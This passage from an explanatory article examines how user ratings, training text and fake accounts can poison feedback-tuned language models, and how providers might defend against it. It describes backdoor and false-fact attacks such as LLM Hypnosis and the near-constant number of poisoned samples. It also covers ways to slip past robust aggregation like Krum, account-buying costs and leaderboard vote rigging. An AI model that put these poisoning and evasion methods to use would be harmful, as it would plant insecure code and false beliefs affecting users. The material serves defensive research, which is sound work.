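A limit on each round cannot stop drift, because the permitted change resets with every release. A provider could instead limit the model's total distance from a thoroughly tested reference model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes such limits, along with automatic re-evaluation when a model drifts too far and logs of what the model learned. It says that none of these measures is fully developed.

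Distance in parameters is a crude measure. Suppose each honest account's update is mostly noise, and the part that all users share has length 0.1τ. Over 1,752 rounds, honest learning could move the model by up to 175τ. A budget that allows this would easily allow the attackers' 1.75τ too. A provider could reset the reference after each thorough evaluation, but any drift that the evaluation missed would then become part of the new reference.

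A yearly budget for each account would be more selective. In the same example, an honest account that took part in every round would contribute a total of about 180τ, mostly from the shared part because the account's noise largely cancels. A hostile account that always pushed the same way would contribute 1,752τ. A cap of 200τ would not affect the honest account and would cut the attackers' total effect from 1.75τ to 0.2τ. This is only a calculation, and an attacker could get around the cap by opening new accounts.

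Researchers have tested softer versions of a budget on the whole model. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for safety. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, it reduced compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training only from 66% to 45%, and cut the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Guo and colleagues' method instead finds the few directions in parameter space that matter most for safe answers and removes most of the training update along them. This step was the main reason SafeAnchor did so well. SafeAnchor also lost only 1.3 points of ordinary performance on the first three subjects.

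Tests should use a fixed reference too. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each release lowers that rate by 0.05 percentage points. A test with 200 prompts has a margin of error of about four points, so comparing each release with the previous one would not reveal the change. After 100 releases, or three weeks, the refusal rate would be five points below the original model's.

SafeAnchor includes such a test. After each subject, it compares the model's refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts with the original model's. If the rate has fallen by more than 5%, it trains the model briefly on safety examples to repair the damage. The repair ran after three of the 15 checks. Together, the check and repair added 1.5 points to the final safety score, far less than the limits on direction did. The check covered only refusals, not the truthfulness and bias that make up the rest of the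 score.

### Replaying old data

A provider can also include examples of the behaviour it wants to keep in every round of training. The most reliable version in Alssum and colleagues' tests stores safety prompts with the safe model's output scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. A third method, learning without forgetting, keeps no old data and penalises changes in the model's internal response to the new data. The table shows the results after training on mathematics data mixed with different shares of harmful examples.

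| Method | Complied, no harmful data | Complied, 10% harmful | Complied, 30% harmful | Harmless prompts refused (10% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 14.4% |

Replay held up even with 30% harmful data, and 50 stored prompts worked almost as well as 250. But the model refused about one harmless prompt in seven. Learning without Forgetting avoided most of these refusals but failed once 20% of the data was harmful. Its results with no harmful data and with 10% are identical on all three tasks, which is odd and a reason to treat them with caution.

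These tests involved one new task. When Guo and colleagues trained on five tasks in sequence, mixing in 10% safety examples slowed the decline, but the score still fell to 50.9. They used a simpler form of replay, without stored outputs, and measured safety differently, so the two studies do not strictly conflict. Still, success after one task is weak evidence that the method would hold up over 1,752 releases.

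Replay could also help with topics that few users touch. If a provider kept trustworthy old examples for obscure libraries and trained on them regularly, the examples would supply the corrective pull that honest users do not. In the table of yearly shifts, raising the share of the accumulated shift removed per round from 0.01% to 1% cuts the yearly shift from 1.61τ to 0.1τ. But the old examples would have to stay correct, and they would slow the model's adjustment when a library really did change.

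### Rolling back

The provider may be able to undo what it fails to prevent by going back to an earlier release, which is easy if it has kept one. At five gigabytes for each release's changes, storage would take about 9 terabytes a year. It is harder to know how far back to go. If somebody discovers a backdoor after six months, the provider may have to discard up to 876 releases and everything that honest users taught the model in that time, or retrain from the last clean version without the suspect accounts.

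Undoing only the harmful part is much harder, because each update builds on the earlier ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters.

Selective rollback has worked for saved notes, which a program can read and edit line by line. After a conversation, Xu and colleagues' defence has another language model inspect each change to the assistant's notes and reverse the risky ones. It cut the harm score to nearly zero with all four models they tried, but also reversed many harmless changes.

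## Attacking through prompts and ratings instead of gradients

Most of the attacks described so far require the attacker to write a model update directly, which users of a chatbot or coding assistant can't do. The evidence only partly supports the idea that this lets a provider use lighter defences than a federated server needs.

### What each attacker controls, knows and can repeat

| | Hacked phone in a federation | Person who writes text the model trains on | Chatbot user who rates replies |
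|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Every number in the update | The prompt and the reply | The prompt and the rating |
| Knows | The current parameters | Usually not the parameters | Only the replies |
| Can repeat | When the server picks the phone | Whenever the provider collects text | Whenever the user likes |

A user who rates outputs has the least control and cannot reward a sentence that the model never produces. Programmers who use Tencent's code-completion model belong in the middle column.

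A chatbot user has to guess how a rating will change the model, but can check the guess by asking each new version a question. At Cursor's release pace, the user could run several tests a day.

### Can data do what a gradient can?

An attacker who controls only data cannot produce every gradient, as Shejwalkar and colleagues showed using the function max(x, y). But Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that in some systems, poisoned data can lead training to the same result as a gradient attack.

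Their theorem covers personalised federated learning, in which each user has a personal model and a shared model ties them together. Training minimises each personal model's error on its owner's data, plus a penalty for its distance from the shared model. With a penalty of λ times the squared distance, a user's update to the shared model is

2λ · (personal model − shared model)

The proof first shows that any update vector corresponds to some personal model, which the attacker can find by solving this equation. It then shows that training recovers this model if the attacker supplies enough data that fits it.

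Suppose the model has one parameter, λ is 0.5, and the attacker wants the shared value to settle at 3. If the honest users' updates at 3 add up to −5, the attacker needs an update of +5 to hold the value there. It therefore supplies data that fits a personal value of 8.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with ten honest users, who held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 images, although their pixel values fell outside the normal range. A version that used valid images needed far more.

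They also tried a penalty that grows with the distance instead of its square. This penalty limits the length of each user's update to λ, however extreme the data, as norm clipping does. The hand-written gradient attack failed against it.

The theorem is a long way from the tuning of a large language model. It requires:

- **A convex loss.** The loss must have a single valley, and a neural network's does not. The theory reaches a neural network only if every layer except the last stays frozen.
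- **An attack that settles down.** The hostile gradients must converge to a fixed vector, and the learning rate must stay constant.
- **Unlimited influence through data.** A user who supplies enough data must always get the personal model they want. A cap on interactions per account breaks this condition.
- **Control of the answers.** The attacker labels the data, whereas a chatbot user can only rate what the model wrote.

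Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extended the idea to neural networks experimentally. They started from a hostile gradient and searched for data points that would produce a similar one. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data left the model no better than random guessing. They call this a worst case. A chatbot user could not carry out the search, because they don't have the model's parameters and cannot write its replies.

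*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that the two threats sometimes differ. For some data, a Byzantine attack can widen the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data more than the worst possible data poisoning can.

### Whether weaker attackers justify simpler defences

Avent and colleagues suggested that a rule designed only for data poisoning might beat one designed for Byzantine clients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that for a large class of problems it cannot do much better. With f of n participants poisoning all of their data, the final error of any training method can be as large as the order of

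(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much honest users disagree and μ is the curvature of the loss. They then showed that the trimmed mean with per-client momentum reaches the same order of error against fully Byzantine clients. A provider that assumes the stronger attacker therefore loses nothing beyond constant factors in the worst case.

The proof assumes that fewer than half of the participants are hostile, that all of them contribute in every round, and that the gradient shrinks only when the loss is close to its lowest value. Tuning a language model on occasional ratings does not meet these conditions. The result is also about the worst case, while a provider may care more about likely attacks.

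*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that plain averaging can be as good as any rule, up to constant factors, when attackers can change only the labels on their data, for example by marking spam as legitimate mail. This restriction keeps a hostile update within some distance A of the average honest gradient, and the result holds if honest participants differ from one another by about as much as A. Ignoring constant factors, with 10% of participants hostile, the squared error is about 0.01 times the squared disagreement among honest participants for the average, 0.016 times for the trimmed mean and 0.1 times for centered clipping.

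The tests used ten participants, one of them hostile. When each participant held images of a single digit, plain averaging did best, though every method fell well short of its own accuracy without an attack. When all ten held similar data, plain averaging was clearly the worst on the simplest model.

Rating a reply resembles changing a label, so this result may apply to chatbots better than the Byzantine theory does. However, a user also picks the prompt, which could make an update unusually long. Clipping would restore the bound on A. Clipping followed by plain averaging takes little compute, and it therefore also has some theoretical support against rating attacks when a provider's users disagree a lot.

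### Planting a false fact with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; later version at the machine-learning conference ICLR, 2026) is the most direct test of an ordinary user's power. The attacker chooses prompts and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, but never edits the training data or the text of a reply.

The attack relies on the model's randomness. The attacker finds a prompt to which the model sometimes gives the wanted reply and sometimes does not, then rewards the one and penalises the other. It works best when the wanted reply appears about half the time. The update used earlier for Tab shows why. Suppose there are two possible replies, the model gives the wanted one with probability p, and the ratings count as +1 and −1. The expected push towards the wanted reply is then proportional to

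2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when p is 50% but only 0.02 when p is 1%. A false statement that the model would almost never make unprompted is therefore hard to reinforce directly, so the attacker needs a contrived context in which the model makes it often. The attack succeeds only if what the model learns in that context carries over to ordinary questions.

Hillel and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and an algorithm that learns from single likes and dislikes. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They invented an animal and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about it. Before this training, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. After the attack it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also contained the question itself. When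 the attacker could write the training examples directly, the figure was 97%.

The attacked models' general ability hardly changed. They stayed at around 60% on a short test of knowledge across many subjects, so a provider that checked only such scores before a release would see nothing wrong.

Two other targets were more realistic. With false financial news, the model picked the planted claim 81% of the time, up from 34%, and still picked it 73% of the time when only 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. With code, the attacker rewarded programs that switch off a standard security check when they contact a website. The model then wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

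The attack on facts was much weaker outside multiple-choice tests. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animal, the model went back to its original answers in every run with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. It gave the false answer only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, and then 16% of the time. They suggest that the attack makes an existing behaviour more common much more easily than it teaches a new fact. Insecure code fits this explanation because the model has already seen plenty of it.

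The attack was weaker when the model was trained with direct preference optimisation, reaching 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but they are far smaller than the 51% and 65% above.

The poisoned share was also far higher than a large provider would see. Ten per cent of all feedback is a lot for one user, and even the lowest share in the dilution test was about 1%. In a dataset of a million examples, like Meta's, 200 ratings would be 0.02%. The experiments trained small open models once, without the filters a company might use. They show that ratings alone can plant a behaviour, but they don't show how many ratings it would take in a commercial model.

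### Why more honest data may not dilute the attack

A few hundred bad ratings may affect a model even when millions of users supply the rest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a simple backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text the model trained on. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were enough at every size and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

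The same pattern held when trained models were tuned to follow instructions. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether a backdoor took hold in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a training step averages over B examples, each example moves the parameters by η/B times its gradient, in the one step where it appears. A set of m poisoned examples therefore contributes a total of about mη/B times their common gradient. Adding clean data adds training steps but does not shrink this total. Clean data weakens the backdoor only if it pushes the same parameters back, and most of it is unrelated to the trigger. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results.

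As with drift, an account that joins more steps accumulates more influence. Souly and colleagues also found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches, so an attacker may do better by spreading feedback over time.

Later studies complicate the idea of a fixed number:

- *SilentCall* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make a hidden call to an outside tool. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.
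- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a more complex behaviour in a model of the same size and then gave it the usual further training. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts on only 0.8% of prompts. With ten times as many, the figure was 20%.
- *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which ones it used. Success ranged from 3% to 80%.
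- In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples never learned to answer in German when a user called Michael appeared in the prompt. Adding clean examples made the attack work. With 30,000 examples in total, it worked best, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned.

The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on the choice of examples, and can range from hundreds to far more than 50,000. But none of these studies found that clean data reliably protects a model, and *Homeopathic Learning* found that it can help the attacker. Clean examples may teach the model when not to show the planted behaviour. In *SilentCall*, the backdoor generally did not activate on ordinary prompts when there was at least as much clean data as poisoned data.

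All four used complete training texts to plant behaviours, so they correspond to the middle column of the first table. The number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their share for ratings too, because Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern in their test with false news, but the exact thresholds do not carry over. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive later safety training, and they found that continued clean training slowly weakened one of them.

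### Poisoned preference pairs

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, attacked preference tuning in 22 open models. In one attack, they rewrote 3% of the preferred replies so that each mentioned a brand or a political topic, and added a short trigger phrase to the corresponding prompts. Averaged over four targets, mentions after the trigger rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently safer. A user could not carry out this attack through ratings alone, because it requires rewriting replies.

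Their other attack is closer to what a user can do. For 5% of the pairs, they added the trigger and swapped the preferred and rejected replies, leaving the text of both replies unchanged. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. In a comparison on one model, a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels did hardly better than the standard one.

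Fu and colleagues also measured how the effect grows with the poisoned share r. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the target "Tesla", the frequency f of mentions followed

log f = 143r − 7.4

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poisoned data can change a model dramatically, but their formula suggests otherwise for small shares. At r = 3%, it predicts that mentions become about 74 times as frequent, rising from 0.06% to 4.5% of replies. At 0.1%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for hostile clients, mentions rise by only 15%, to 0.07%. This seems to conflict with the near-constant count, but Fu and colleagues changed the share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned pairs changed too, and their results cannot show whether the share or the number matters.

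*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used 10% poisoned pairs to make a model speak negatively about AI. The model learned to rank the poisoned replies higher, but this carried over only partly to the replies it wrote itself. Hillel and colleagues saw the same gap between multiple-choice and open questions. But a reward model exists to rank replies, so poisoned ratings may harm it more than they harm the chatbot directly. None of these experiments tested that.

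### One account or hundreds

None of these studies applied clipping, a robust rule or a screen to poisoned ratings, so what follows is inference from how the defences work. Suppose a provider has 2,000 ratings, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. Of these, 1,800 come from 900 honest accounts with two ratings each, and 200 are hostile. The attacker's share of the total weight depends on how the provider counts:

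| Weighting | One account with 200 ratings | 200 accounts with one rating each |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts equally | 10% | 10% |
| At most 20 ratings per account | 1.1% | 10% |
| Every account counts equally | 0.1% | 18% |

Simple limits provide most of the defence against a single account. A cap of 20 ratings keeps the attacker well below the 100 that changed the model's answers about financial news. Weighting accounts equally reduces the attacker's influence further, and clipping prevents the account from compensating with a larger update.

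When the attacker uses 200 accounts, a cap has no effect. Equal weighting nearly doubles the attacker's share, because each hostile account then counts as much as an honest account with two ratings. Clipping still bounds the total shift, but the bound is loose, at 18% of the maximum.

If the single account's 200 ratings are all on nearly the same prompt, their updates point the same way and combine into a long update, which Multi-Krum would probably discard. The attacker can avoid this by making half of the ratings ordinary. Let s be the typical length of the update from one rating, and suppose ratings on unrelated prompts produce updates in unrelated directions. The squared distance between two honest accounts is then about s², but between the attacker and an honest account it is about 0.75s², because averaging so many ordinary ratings removes most of their noise, so Krum would tend to favour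 the attacker.

With 200 accounts, the attacker can add one ordinary rating to each. The attacker's accounts are then as close to honest users as honest users are to one another, and they are even closer to each other, so Multi-Krum would keep them. The coordinate-wise median would do better on a topic that nobody else raises, but it would also block honest corrections on that topic, just as it loses the Icelandic speakers' feedback.

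A provider can screen for suspicious patterns in the ratings. One account with 200 ratings about an animal that no other user mentions is easy to find. Two hundred new accounts that all raise the same obscure subject would also stand out if the provider counts accounts by topic, and FoolsGold's comparison of updates might catch them too. A provider could also ignore ratings on replies that mostly repeat text from the prompt, because contrived prompts often have to spell out the reply the attacker wants. This filter would discard some honest feedback from people who ask a model to edit or quote their own text.

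Hostile ratings are harder to detect on popular topics, such as code that fetches data from a website, because thousands of people ask about them. Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that poisoned data is also harder to prove malicious than a strange gradient. The user can always claim that the ratings are sincere, and where there is no agreed right answer, nobody can disprove this.

The attack may also become easier to hide once it starts to work. When a release answers an ordinary question with the reply the attacker wants 10% of the time, 2p(1 − p) is 0.18, about nine times its value at 1%. The attacker could then stop using contrived prompts and rate the answers to questions that look like everyone else's.

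The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data, so a lasting budget for each account, like the one against drift, would help here too. With a lifetime limit of 20 ratings per account on any one topic, an attack that needs 100 ratings takes five accounts, and one that needs 1,000 takes 50. How well the limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

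## Coordinated campaigns and fake accounts

Most of the defences described so far count accounts, but one person can open many accounts. Security researchers call multiple accounts controlled by one person Sybil accounts. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that a network without a central authority cannot rule them out except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal resources. A provider is a central authority and can check who its users are, but those checks also burden honest users.

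### What an account costs

Many websites ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message. SIM farms, which hold large numbers of SIM cards, sell these confirmations. The University of Cambridge tracks their daily prices for over 500 platforms. According to bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, the average price of one confirmation is 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, and 12 for Amazon. Prices are higher in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

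A chatbot account that requires only a phone number would presumably also cost about 10 cents, so 300 accounts would cost $30. By comparison, 300 phones for model poisoning would cost $7,500 at $25 each, and they would still have to be hacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of users a realistic limit for data poisoners. For a provider with a million accounts, that is 1,000 accounts, which would cost about $100, so the limit may be too low for a service that anyone can join.

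A provider can raise the price by training only on feedback from accounts that meet some condition.

| Condition | Attacker's cost for 300 accounts | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed phone number | About $30 | The provider learns their number |
| Subscription at $20 a month | $6,000 a month | People who cannot pay have no influence |
| Government photo ID | 300 stolen, bought or borrowed identities | The provider can link conversations to a legal name, and people without documents have no influence |

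Requiring photo ID is especially intrusive for a chatbot, because people ask it about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The provider could let anyone use the model and ask for identification only before training on someone's feedback. The model would then not learn from people who refused, and they probably differ from the people who agreed.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a less intrusive check in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one digital credential, which they could use to prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. The provider could then count people instead of accounts. An attacker would have to persuade 300 people to lend their credentials, which is possible but would cost far more than 10 cents each. People would also need to trust an issuer and qualify for its credential.

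### When a campaign outnumbers everyone else on a topic

Suppose a million users take part in a round, and 200 honest ones ask about an obscure library. A campaign with 300 accounts makes up 0.03% of all users but 60% of the 500 who ask about the library. For the relevant parameter, the 200 honest users send +1, the campaign accounts send −1 and everyone else sends 0.

| Rule | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
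|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | +0.0002 | −0.0001 |
| Median over all users | 0 | 0 |
| Average over users who touched the topic | +1 | −0.2 |
| Median over users who touched the topic | +1 | −1 |

The median over all users ignores the topic, so it blocks the campaign but also loses the honest feedback, as it did with the Icelandic speakers. The median over only the users who touched the topic follows the campaign completely, which is worse than the average, since the average gives some weight to the 200.

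Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied the same problem in online voting, where most items get few votes and some get none from honest people. One hostile voter can set the median of an item that nobody else has rated. Their alternative, the quadratically regularised median, is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|

where θ_n is voter n's score and L is a limit that the organiser chooses. The z² term pulls the result towards 0, and each voter can move it by at most L. F hostile voters can therefore move it by at most F · L, even if they are the majority.

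With L = 0.001, the 200 honest users alone give a result of +0.2, and adding the campaign lowers it to −0.1. The campaign still wins, but it moves the parameter by 0.3 instead of 2. The drawback is that 200 people who agree completely get only a fifth of the change they ask for, and 1,000 are needed to get all of it. With L = 0.01, the 200 would get the full +1, but the campaign would then get the full −1. Allouah and colleagues also give a rule that returns the plain average once enough people have voted, but for scores between −1 and 1 and L = 0.001, it needs 8,000 voters, far more than an obscure library has.

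The problem is clearest in recommender systems, where each film or game often has its own parameters, updated only by the people who have interacted with it. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used data from the games platform Steam, with 3,753 users and 5,134 games. About 97% of the games had fewer than 200 interactions. An attacker with 5% of the clients has 197 accounts, enough to outnumber the honest users of nearly every game.

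Without an attack, the game recommender ranked a game the user had really played among its top five 57.3% of the time, when that game was mixed with about 100 others. With plain averaging and 3% of clients hostile, all sending the same random noise for every game, that fell to 1.4%, which is worse than guessing at random (about 5%). Limiting each hostile client to as many games as the busiest honest user left the figure at 4.3%. With 5% of clients hostile, the attacks also severely damaged systems protected by the median or norm clipping. On a second type of recommender with 10% hostile clients, the median did worse than the average, because on little-known games it returned the attackers' value undiluted.

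Those attackers wrote their updates directly. Fake ratings, which sellers have long used to promote their products, had much less effect. An attack that only flipped the labels in the training data lowered the Steam figure to 47.9% and made almost no difference on two film datasets. But that attack did not concentrate on little-known games, whereas a campaign against one obscure library would have a little-known target.

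A language model has no separate parameters for each library, so a campaign would not gain such precise control. For the same reason, the provider would find it hard to decide which users "touched" a topic. Counting accounts by subject would still reveal a sudden rise from 200 accounts to 500.

### Tay and the chatbot leaderboards

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said a group of users had coordinated an attack on a weakness it had missed in testing. In many of the worst messages, Tay was repeating what users had told it to say, so it is unclear how much it had learned from them. Tests before each release would catch anything so blatant, but probably not a change in the advice about one library.

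Researchers have measured more precisely how many votes it takes to manipulate a chatbot leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Meta's helpfulness model also uses to learn from pairs of replies.

- *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and improved a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes.
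- *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving a model one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising one low-ranked model by four places took 381 votes, while the model in fifth place needed 3,127 for the same climb.
- Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Gains of two or three places took under 2% of the votes. With up to 10,000 votes, some models climbed 20 places.

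All three sets of results come from adding votes to past data, because rigging the live site would have corrupted a ranking that people use. The live site might also have detected some of the votes.

The attack takes few votes because a vote can help a model that is not in the contest. With 129 models drawn at random, a given model appears in only about one contest in 65, so an attacker who votes only for that model wastes most visits. But whenever a close rival faces a third model, a vote for the third model lowers the rival's score. Fleisig and colleagues explain this through the Borda count, an old election method that scores each candidate by how many others voters rank below it. The Bradley–Terry formula implicitly produces the same ranking, so it has the same weakness.

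The attacker has to know which models wrote the replies. For models with public parameters, Fleisig and colleagues checked which one gave the observed reply the highest probability, and were right over 80% of the time. For the others, they compared the reply with a fresh one from each candidate and were right about 40% to 50% of the time. Another attack skips this step: supporters of a model that is unusually good at Amharic can write every prompt in Amharic and vote honestly. Combining these methods with submitting extra copies of carefully chosen models raised a model by up to 45 places.

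Users of a deployed chatbot already know which model they are rating, and they choose the prompts. A campaign for longer answers, for example, could ask only questions that need long answers and rate the answers sincerely. Han and colleagues suggest using Meta's heart-predicting model to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, so a campaign that shifted that model's predictions could also influence which versions the company releases.

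### How a small group can steer a model

People who depend on an algorithm sometimes cooperate to change what it does. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group must be. The members agree on a signal, such as an unusual character placed in their CVs, and on the answer they want the model to give whenever it sees the signal. Success S is the probability that the model gives that answer when someone adds the signal to an ordinary input. For a learner that always picks the likeliest answer,

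S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ

where α is the group's share of the population, ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly ordinary data favour a different answer.

If one ordinary input in 10,000 contains the signal and Δ is 1, a group with 0.1% of the users succeeds at least 90% of the time, and one with 0.05% succeeds at least 80% of the time. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is 0 and in theory a group of any size succeeds. The formula gives a lower bound, which can be well below the actual success rate. For the 300 accounts in the local-majority example, the bound is only 33%, although this learner would follow the campaign every time if both sides asked the same questions.

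Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using a language model that labelled each CV with IT skills. In over 2,000 training runs, fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough for an almost perfect success rate. The position of the added character in the CV hardly mattered, provided nobody else used that character. The better the provider trained the model, the smaller the group altering CVs could be.

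A group whose members could change their CVs but not the labels needed a few hundred people. In the theory, the required size depends on p, the lowest probability that an ordinary input already has the wanted label. When p is 10%, the group must be about nine times as large as one that can also change labels. Chatbot users who can only rate replies, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, face a similar limit.

Music fans can coordinate to influence a recommender without faking anything. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) trained a song recommender from the streaming service Deezer on playlists from Spotify. The fans in their simulation each added the same new song to a playlist they owned. Placing it just before a very popular song or just after a rare one worked much better than putting it in the same position in every playlist, which achieved little.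 Nearly half the songs in the data appeared only once, so a single playlist can largely determine what the model recommends after one of them.

With as few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the data, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the playlists. If 60 playlists are 0.006% of the total, a 25-fold increase would mean recommending the song to about 0.15% of listeners. That would matter a great deal to an unknown artist but very little to the service.

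Real people also make mistakes that software does not. In Karan, Vincent and colleagues' *Sync or Sink* (2025), some members of a group used the wrong character in their CVs or put it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group of 0.25% in which a tenth of the members made mistakes did better than a group twice that size in which 40% did. One person running 300 accounts with a script would avoid this problem, which gives fake campaigns an advantage over genuine ones. Competing campaigns can also get in each other's way. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that a group's success then depends on the size of the other groups and whether they want the same answer.

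Clipping and noise make it harder for a group to manipulate a model. To steer the model to any parameters it chooses, a group that makes up a fraction α of users must cancel out the effect of everyone else's data, which takes an average gradient (1 − α)/α times as long as theirs. A group of 0.1% of users would need an average gradient 999 times as long, which clipping prevents. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, trained models on four datasets with clipping and different amounts of privacy noise. The stronger the privacy, the larger the group had to be to succeed. But the noise also lowered the models' accuracy, and they conclude that a company cannot shut out a sizeable group this way and still have a competitive model.

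### Telling a campaign from an attack

The hidden character in a CV works the same way as a backdoor trigger, but Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". The groups they consider are workers and consumers whose interests differ from the company's. Gig workers, for instance, have little control over the algorithms that set their work. A musicians' union collected more than 28,000 signatures in its campaign for better treatment by Spotify.

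Suppose an association of blind programmers asks its 300 members to mark down every reply that contains a diagram. The provider would see 300 accounts rating the same kind of reply in the same way within a few days, just as it would if one person had bought the accounts for $30 and used them to do this. A robust aggregation rule or a screen such as FoolsGold would treat both cases alike, because its only input is the updates.

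Several other differences could help the provider decide:

- **Whether the accounts belong to different people.** Identity checks can establish this, at the cost described above.
- **Whether the ratings are sincere.** The blind programmers really do find diagrams useless. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner allow each fan to change a playlist by only one song, so that it remains one the fan would want to play. Fake profiles have no listener to satisfy.
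- **What the model would do if the campaign succeeded.** Replies without diagrams for people who use screen readers harm nobody, while code with a security hole harms everyone who runs it.

None of these is enough alone. Real people can sincerely want a model to insult a minority, and one person with fake accounts can ask for something sensible. The effect on other users seems the most important of the three, because the provider has to answer for it. Coordination alone is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove bad faith.

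The provider is also a poor judge of campaigns against its own interests. Solanki and colleagues warn that a company could present limits on users' influence as privacy protection, though they found no evidence that any company had done so. If the provider had an open way to receive complaints from groups, the blind programmers would not need to organise their ratings and could avoid the problem.

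One automatic approach gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. X uses it in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. The algorithm models each rating as

overall tendency + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

If only one political camp likes a note, the last term accounts for its ratings and the estimated helpfulness stays low. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is weak. The algorithm also drops raters who repeatedly disagree with its decisions.

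Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. When hostile raters marked down every helpful note, the filter removed most of these raters as long as they made up less than about 10% of the total. At about 12%, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter stopped working, and the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. A coordinated group making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes with a particular leaning. The exact threshold is uncertain because the raters were simulated and the 12% result comes from one dataset per setting, but it is far below the 50% that the median can withstand in theory.

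Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes under realistic conditions. It also needs many ratings of the same item, which chatbot replies don't get. A provider could apply it to types of reply, such as answers with diagrams, but the blind programmers would then need support from people who can see the diagrams.

### Making honesty the best strategy

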